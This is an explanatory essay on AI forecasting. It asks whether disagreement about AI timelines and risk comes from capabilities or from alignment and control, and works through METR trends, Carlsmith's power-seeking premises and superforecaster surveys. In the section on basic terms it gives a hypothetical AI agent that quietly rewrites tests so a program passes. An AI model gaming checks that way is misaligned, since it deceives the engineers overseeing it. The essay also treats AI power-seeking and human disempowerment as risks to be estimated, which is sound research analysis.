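# Why uncertainty about AI timelines is often put down to alignment and control rather than to capabilities

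## What forecasters of AI disagree about

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, how quickly the world will change after that, and how likely the result is to be a catastrophe. They include research groups, academics, company heads and skilled generalists, and their answers differ widely. Some expect AI to outdo the best human experts within a year or two, while others don't expect this before the 2040s. One common explanation is that nearly everyone now agrees on roughly where AI capabilities are heading, and that the remaining dispute is over whether people can align and control what they build. That explanation combines at least three claims, all of which use terms that forecasters use in different ways.

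### The basic terms

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a recent example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

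A capability trajectory is the path of what AI systems can do over time, whatever their goals and whoever controls them. The evaluation organisation METR tracks one such path by estimating how long the software tasks that AI completes with 80% success would take a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half in April 2026 and passed three hours in May. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. A timeline gives the date when a path like this reaches a chosen level. Two people can accept every measurement so far and still give different dates because they expect the trend to continue differently. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over how far METR's trend will exceed exponential growth as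 computing power and algorithms improve, and say that different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI, or the world it changes, advances once AI can do most intellectual work. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks the dispute is still mostly about speed. In the newsletter's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests imagining that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of scientists in batteries, materials, robotics and similar fields, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On a slow view, AI also has to automate the physical industry behind it, so the transformation takes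 years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect little more than one year of progress per calendar year.

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the aims its makers intend. Control is people's ability to oversee, correct or stop a system even if it is not aligned. If an engineer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent quietly rewrites the tests, alignment has failed. Control has still worked if a monitor flags the edit and the engineer undoes it and shuts the agent down. Nobody knows how well either will work on systems far more capable than people. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment at OpenAI, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

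A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually by a stated date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing writers on AI risk. These figures often come with conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's 50% as the chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, so it doesn't allow for a slowdown (a deliberate pause or delay in developing or releasing AI).

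Forecasts of AI risk can depend heavily on assumptions about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Changing the assumption about capabilities raised the estimate fivefold, without a separate question about alignment.

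Forecasters disagree with one another about when transformative AI will arrive, and each is also uncertain about their own estimate. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI with transformative effects, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom Ord cites as a leading advocate of early dates, had a median of 2030 at the time for a similar milestone, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some year after 2050. Their medians are eight years apart, but each interval spans more than two decades, so they disagree by much less than either is uncertain. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of much the same distribution. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that ten or twenty years is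 more likely, both are right on Ord's distribution.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Each accounted for roughly half. This figure pools all the panel's questions, so the split may differ for forecasts of dates alone, but explaining why experts differ from one another clearly leaves much of the variation unexplained.

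### Who makes the forecasts

Some dedicated forecasting groups, such as the AI Futures Project, build explicit models, and others, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, run standing surveys. The field is fairly small, and the research organisation Epoch AI produced *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* jointly with the AI Futures Project and the survey publisher AI Digest. Members of these groups still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo debated timelines with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects much later dates. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, publishes another much-quoted forecast, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews alongside those of other kinds of forecaster.

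Safety researchers such as Christiano work on alignment and control, and forecast partly to decide what to work on. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts come mostly from surveys. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of predicting world events, and many know little more about AI than an attentive newspaper reader. Heads of AI companies see unreleased systems, and they also sell the technology they make forecasts about. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI within two to three years.

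People also disagree about how far to trust each kind of forecaster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared their predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had been much too slow, AI experts less so, and company heads slightly too fast. Over a thousand machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's scoring is informal and relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, and accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence about forecasts that reach decades ahead. But the comparison does show that different kinds of forecaster erred by very different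 amounts on capabilities alone.

### What "AGI" means

The milestone people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term is vague. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra quotes this definition in Planned Obsolescence and argues that the term "practically begs to be watered down". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to people conflating generality, the range of things a system can do, with level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's systems do.

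In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is a good landmark for hikers planning a route from the valley but a poor one once they are in the mist and arguing about whether they have reached it.

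Forecasters who want to avoid the argument choose something more specific, and their dates then refer to different events.

| Source | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
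| Kanchwala | Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years, as of 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | Metaculus | AGI, by a four-part definition | 50% by 2033, as of February 2026 |
| Planned Obsolescence | Ajeya Cotra | AI population that could maintain and copy itself with no humans alive | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Patel | Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
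| Forecasting Research Institute | Median LEAP expert | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" can therefore mean systems years apart in ability. One may mean a somewhat better version of the model that impressed Huang, and the other may mean Cotra's self-sufficient population, which would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations by itself. If the first puts p(doom) at 1% and the second at 40%, a listener who has heard them agree on the date will naturally assume they disagree about alignment, but they may disagree mainly about what will exist in 2030. Planned Obsolescence adds that people with the very earliest dates are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder AGI.

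Different definitions do not fully explain the disagreement, though. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can automate all white-collar work about two decades before the median LEAP expert expects LEAP's milestone, even though LEAP's is no more demanding. LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November, and LEAP counts its milestone as reached only when a majority of panellists agree that it has been. Those differences might account for a few years of the gap, but the rest looks like an ordinary disagreement about capabilities.

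### Three claims inside the usual explanation

Someone who puts the uncertainty down to alignment and control may be making any of these claims:

1. The risk claim: people differ about risk because they differ about alignment, not about dates.
2. The delay claim: the date itself is uncertain because trouble with alignment or control may hold things up.
3. The private-doubt claim: what a single forecaster is unsure about is mostly alignment.

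Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose everyone in the field is sure that AGI will come in 2032 and that nobody will slow it down, but half are certain that alignment will work and half are certain that it will fail. Only the risk claim is true in this case, because nobody expects a delay and no individual has any doubts. Now suppose everyone agrees about alignment and expects an accident to make governments halt development, but nobody can guess for how long. Then only the delay claim is true, because the forecasters agree with each other and are unsure about politics rather than alignment. Finally, suppose everyone is sure of 2032, expects no halt, and gives alignment a 50% chance of working. Then only the private-doubt claim is true.

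Forecasters disagree about both capabilities and control. In the debate that Patel hosted, the main difference was over capabilities. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. How well such AIs would treat people was a separate crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, covers both kinds of disagreement. On control, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The gap was nearly as wide for the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, with averages of 1.9 and 3.2. Supporting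 the risk claim requires evidence that can separate these beliefs, which was the purpose of a 2023 adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters.

The delay claim needs different evidence, because many published dates assume no delay. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Christiano's estimate in Patel, a 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, also assumes that nobody slows down. The spread in a forecast made on that assumption cannot come from the chance of a pause, although it may still reflect alignment problems that slow the work without anyone ordering a halt. The assumption is a large one, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that collective action to limit the pace would lengthen these timelines, and Forecasting Research Institute panellists gave even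 odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

An individual forecaster's uncertainty is visible only in their full set of probabilities. Christiano's published numbers suggest that this uncertainty need not centre on alignment. He gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within the year and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press on, so he is almost as uncertain about the first as about the second.

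### Why the explanation might be popular

If forecasters do tend to name alignment and control as the main source of uncertainty, this may reflect a real difference in the evidence. Capabilities can be measured with public test results, which ought to bring opinions closer together, whereas nobody can yet test an alignment method on a system far beyond human ability. If this explanation is right, the pattern should appear among academics and superforecasters as well as safety researchers.

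Selection would have a similar effect. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to join a forecasting group or take up safety research, so those who do will agree about dates more than the wider profession does. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but most of the safety researchers disagreed. The survey has its own selection problem, however, because only one in ten of the people invited responded, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

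The remaining possible explanation is that people habitually repeat an attribution they learned from colleagues, even after the evidence has changed. A change in forecasts during 2026 offers a way to look for this. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone on the forecast thought it likely in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues name a METR report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic as the biggest single cause. People who follow the subject full time had therefore made a large revision about capabilities within three months. Anyone basing the attribution on evidence should have shifted some weight towards capabilities over those months, whereas someone repeating it from habit would not have.

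## How a disagreement can be divided among its causes

If two forecasters disagree mostly about alignment, then alignment accounts for more than half of the difference between their numbers. To check this, we need both forecasters to break their totals into the same parts, and we need a rule for working out how much each part contributes to the difference. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) provided a set of parts, which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Reviewers and superforecasters gave their own numbers for the same parts over the next two years. AI has changed so much since then that these forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people believe now, but they show the method well because everyone answered the same questions.

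### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power over people would help those plans along. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

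1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
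5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplied together, Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises come to about 5%. The timelines premise is about capabilities, alignment difficulty is about alignment, and the next two premises are largely about control, since they depend on whether people notice the trouble and correct it. He gives alignment difficulty 40% because training selects systems by their behaviour without directly setting their aims, though he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. For disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of everything. In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10% but didn't publish new figures for each premise, so any comparison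 by premise has to use the 2021 figures.

### Where Carlsmith and the superforecasters part

In 2022, Good Judgment, a company that runs a panel of superforecasters, asked 21 of them about the six premises. They first answered alone, then debated as a team with some other colleagues, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

Each total is a product, so the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios for the individual premises. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the premises' shares add up to the whole gap. In this table, a positive figure means that Carlsmith was more worried.

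| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −0.21 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −0.12 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −0.37 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | +0.96 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | +2.08 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | +0.87 |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | +3.20 |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. If they had disagreed with him only on those three, their overall risk estimate would have been twice his. Their estimate was lower than his entirely because of the later premises, and the premise about disempowerment accounts for 65% of the gap. Carlsmith thought it eight times as likely as they did that trillion-dollar failures would end with humanity permanently losing power.

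Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about risk for reasons other than dates, so half of the risk claim holds for them. The other half does not, because the superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did but expected people to contain the failures. Part of the gap isn't about forecasting, because Carlsmith regards the catastrophe premise as substantially a question of ethics.

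The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their stated totals was 1%. Multiplying the medians need not give the median total. Suppose three people judge two premises, and give 10% and 100%, 100% and 10%, and 20% and 20%. Their totals are 10%, 10% and 4%, so the median total is 10%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%. People's stated totals can also differ from the product of their own figures. One superforecaster's six figures multiply to 0.4%, but that person put the overall risk at 15%. In the first round, when everyone worked alone, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, which was higher than the median total of 0.3%.

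Using the superforecasters' stated total of 1% shrinks their gap with Carlsmith from a factor of 25 to a factor of 5, but the gap still lies in the last three premises. The superforecasters' first three premises multiply to 42%, so a total of 1% implies about 2.4% for the last three together, compared with 25% for Carlsmith.

There are two reasons to be cautious about reading the superforecasters as the more bullish side on capabilities. The same group gave only a 40% chance to AGI by 2070, against 80% for APS systems, so the sign of the timelines row depends on Carlsmith's choice of milestone. The median also hides a wide spread, since individual superforecasters working alone gave the timelines premise probabilities from 5% to over 90%.

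Carlsmith also wrote that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. That tenfold range is larger than the fivefold gap between his stated total and theirs.

### Which premise divides the reviewers

Open Philanthropy also asked a more varied group to review Carlsmith's argument, and ten of them published their figures under their own names. They include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both now at the AI Futures Project; the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace; and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's figures for all six premises. The ten reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

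Three premises divided them most. The table measures the spread by the standard deviation, first in percentage points and then in natural logs.

| Premise | Lowest and highest | Spread in points | Spread in logs | Spread in logs without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% to 85% | 26 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 90% | 29 | 2.04 | 0.57 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 32 | 1.57 | 0.53 |

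The premise the reviewers disagreed about most is different in each column. It was disempowerment in percentage points, alignment difficulty in logs, and timelines when Thorstad is left out. Logs are the better measure for a product, since cutting a premise from 10% to 0.1% divides the total by a hundred but lowers the premise by less than ten percentage points. But logs also give great weight to tiny probabilities, and Thorstad gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty when nobody else went below 15%. The result that this group disagreed mostly about alignment therefore depends on one philosopher's estimate.

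Individual pairs differ just as much. Lifland's total was 30% and Wallace's was 2%. Lifland gave the timelines premise 65% and Wallace gave it 10%, which accounts for 64% of the gap in logs over the five premises that both answered. They disagreed mostly about when APS systems would become possible. Between Soares and Carlsmith, timelines account for only about a tenth of the gap, while alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for nearly a third each.

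### The multiple-stage objection

Soares doubts that the six-premise figures measure anyone's beliefs well. Soares argues that people give each step close to even odds because they like to look reasonably uncertain, so an argument with *n* steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% between the two.

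The objection also concerns how people estimate probabilities that assume the earlier premises are true. If the world has reached the fourth stage of a scenario that someone described in advance, whatever brought it that far will probably take it further, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%. Few people set them that high. Soares suspects he makes the same mistake. His figures gave a 77% chance of catastrophe when he used three steps and 69% when he used six.

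Soares adds that it matters whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong, so survival needs only one of them to go right. Soares instead supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and will feel just as sensibly cautious as Carlsmith's readers do.

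In his own review, Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it gets out of control. He thinks they should ask whether the world reaches a state in which nobody anywhere deploys a system that disempowers humanity. That is hard to achieve with many developers, so very high probabilities of failure may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

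Carlsmith told Soares that some arguments really do have many independent steps, such as a forecast that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He said the skill lies in working out how many steps an argument has. He thinks this one has at least three: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. A reasonable person, in his view, can be unsure about each separately. He also rejected the idea that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, because people might still survive with less time or a less competent research community. He replied to Lifland that asking how the world reaches a good state also raises many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

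Carlsmith's report partly tests whether the number of premises changes the result. In an appendix, he reduces the argument from six premises to three, with 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for everything after that, and again gets about 5%. He concedes that this is weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in six premises. Soares said a different sort of check would satisfy him only if it also set out survival as a chain of things that must all go right.

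The objection weakens the totals more than it weakens the division of a disagreement. Soares and Carlsmith both gave figures for the three-premise version as well as the six-premise one, and timelines account for about a tenth of the gap between them in both versions. The superforecasters gave disempowerment 5%, so they did not drift towards even odds either. They may still not have properly imagined a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, in which case their low figure reflects difficulty with conditional reasoning as well as a view about control. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his own figure for that premise, because worlds with trillion-dollar failures and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed.

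The cause assigned to a disagreement also depends on how the argument is divided into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers the same ground as Carlsmith but treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. Someone who is sure both that AI systems will have the wrong aims and that they won't seek power in pursuing them would reject Carlsmith's premise of alignment difficulty, but on the other list would fully accept misalignment and reject only power-seeking.

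### Beliefs that interact

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so taking logs divides the gap between his estimate and a superforecaster's into a separate part for each premise. Replacing one of his figures with the superforecaster's changes the total by the same factor, whatever order the figures are replaced in. The effects of many beliefs about AI are harder to separate. Carlsmith's reason for doubting that large failures would end in disempowerment applied especially to slow takeoffs, so his 40% for that premise combines a higher figure for a fast takeoff with a lower one for a slow takeoff. A disagreement recorded under disempowerment could therefore come from a disagreement about takeoff speed, which is a question about capabilities.

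An invented example shows what this does to the arithmetic. A gives an 80% chance of a fast takeoff, and thinks people will lose control with probability 50% if it is fast and 10% if it is slow. B gives a fast takeoff 10%, and puts the chance of losing control at 30% if it is fast and 2% if it is slow. Their totals are:

- A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- B: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048

The gap is 37.2 percentage points. To find out how much of it comes from takeoff, we can give A the same view of takeoff as B and leave everything else alone. A's total then falls to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, a drop of 28 points, or 75% of the gap.

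If the order is reversed, A adopts B's view of control first, and the total falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244. Adopting B's view of takeoff then lowers it by a further 19.6 points, or 53% of the gap, to 0.048.

The two answers differ because A thinks a fast takeoff adds 40 points to the risk, while B thinks it adds 28. Changing A's mind about takeoff therefore accounts for more of the gap if it happens before A adopts B's view of control. About 23% of the gap depends on the two beliefs jointly, and no fact about A or B determines which belief that share should be assigned to.

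The usual solution is to average each cause's share over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. In this example, it attributes 64% of the gap to takeoff. The average is a convention, and the range from 53% to 75% is more informative because it shows that takeoff explains more than half of the gap in either order. If the range had been 40% to 65%, whether the disagreement was "mostly about takeoff" would have depended on which belief one swapped first.

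Working this out requires each forecaster's probability of losing control under a fast takeoff and under a slow one. Neither a published p(doom) nor a timeline gives these two probabilities. Splitting a panel's spread into disagreement between forecasters and individual uncertainty doesn't show which beliefs interact either.

### How the time available affects the odds

AI timelines and alignment interact in much the same way, because later arrival leaves more time to prepare. Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds. Most of the chance of survival in his 2070 forecast came from the possibility that AGI would arrive later than he expected.

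In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), volunteers estimate the risk separately for different arrival dates. In November 2025 the estimates were 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. Measured between the midpoints of these periods, the estimated risk at first falls by about three percentage points for each year AGI arrives later, then by less than one, and then levels off.

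Suppose two people accept those figures, so they agree about how likely AI is to go wrong for any given date of arrival. One is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and the other that it will arrive in 2050. The date is their only disagreement, but it gives them p(doom)s of 50% and 16%. They will also give very different answers if asked how likely people are to solve alignment in time, and a listener will wrongly conclude that they disagree about alignment. Dividing their disagreement among Carlsmith's premises would not correct the mistake. Both people are certain of AGI by 2070, so the timelines row would show no gap and the later rows would contain all of it.

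This could affect the comparison with the superforecasters. They gave AGI only a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, so some of their confidence that people would contain failures may have come from expecting to have decades to learn how. We can't tell how much from their figures for the six premises. Asking both sides about the risk from systems that arrive in one particular year would have separated their beliefs about containment from their beliefs about timing.

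Estimates of how much an extra year reduces the risk also differ. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superintelligence would have carried a 50% risk of catastrophe had it arrived immediately, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. The constant rate is a compromise between opposing tendencies. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would make early years more valuable. But the number of researchers is growing, and experiments become more relevant as the systems they use become more like the dangerous ones, which would make later years more valuable. At McAleese's rate, an eight-year disagreement about dates, such as the one between Ord's median and Kokotajlo's, changes the risk by about eight percentage points. On the Metaculus figures, moving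 AGI from the late 2020s to the 2030s changes it by 22 points.

The Metaculus figures may overstate how much delaying a given project by ten years would reduce the risk. If AGI arrives early, that probably also means progress was sudden or developers were racing, and either could raise the risk by itself.

The time available for safety work depends on political will as well as on when AGI arrives. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much time political will can secure. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of safety work during a slow and controlled takeoff, and action by the US government might allow one to three years. A leading AI company acting alone could use only its lead over competitors, perhaps two to nine months. In the fourth of Greenblatt's five plans, a small team inside a company gets a limited share of the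 computing power and little support from anyone else. Two forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive and how hard alignment is can therefore differ widely about the risk if one expects governments to secure ten years and the other expects a company to have six months.

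## Disagreement about when capabilities arrive

Forecasters' median dates for AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all intellectual work still run from the late 2020s to the 2050s, although they mostly agree about the recent past because they look at the same test results. The usual explanation assumes that forecasters roughly agree about when AGI will arrive, which partly determines how much time people will have to prepare.

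### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is a good test because people from several professions answer the same precisely worded questions. When Murphy and colleagues described the panel in November 2025, it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has a theme, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey on AI's role in developing AI.

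Panellists often give a range as well as a best guess. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave a middle estimate of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Murphy and colleagues used such ranges to calculate that 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

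Suppose one expert centres a forecast on 2035 and another on 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The centres each lie ten years from their midpoint of 2045, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. They disagree a great deal, but neither would be astonished if the other turned out to be right.

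The questions behind the 49–51 split were about AI progress, its use in science and its spread through society. The panel disagreed widely on them even though no one raised alignment. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Computer scientists disagree among themselves, as do economists, and profession explains little of the overall disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between the professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

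LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI comes from the panel's June 2026 update. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. Some of this uncertainty isn't about capabilities, because the definition requires a commercially available system. A panellist who expects regulators to block its release would give a later date.

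There are also signs that opinions are converging. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is a level 8 technology and agriculture a level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. This fits the idea that public evidence about capabilities brings opinions together, but these are averages, and people within each group can still differ widely.

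In December 2025 the institute corrected the wording of one of LEAP's most quoted results. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 25%, and so might someone who sees a 25% chance that the whole panel will choose it. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, so panellists who expected less than that had no suitable option. The AGI question avoids the confusion over votes because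 panellists directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

### How a trend becomes a date

Many forecasters extend a measured trend, usually the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and times them, runs each AI six times on every task, and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

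*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were so good that METR said its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it then added harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

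If the trend continues unchanged, the date at which AI reaches a chosen target is:

date = today + log₂(target length ÷ present length) × doubling time

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. A target of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, is 74 times the present 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it about 22 months after November 2026, in September 2028. A 6,000-hour target takes 7.8 doublings, or 28 months. The table adds two more targets and the older doubling time.

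| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two weeks' work) | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

If growth is exponential at a steady rate, large disagreements about the target make little difference to the date. Setting the target at a century of work instead of a year adds only two years to the wait. The doubling time matters more, since going back to the seven-month pace would nearly double every wait.

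Measurement errors also matter less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's chart to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would shift the dates in the table by about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

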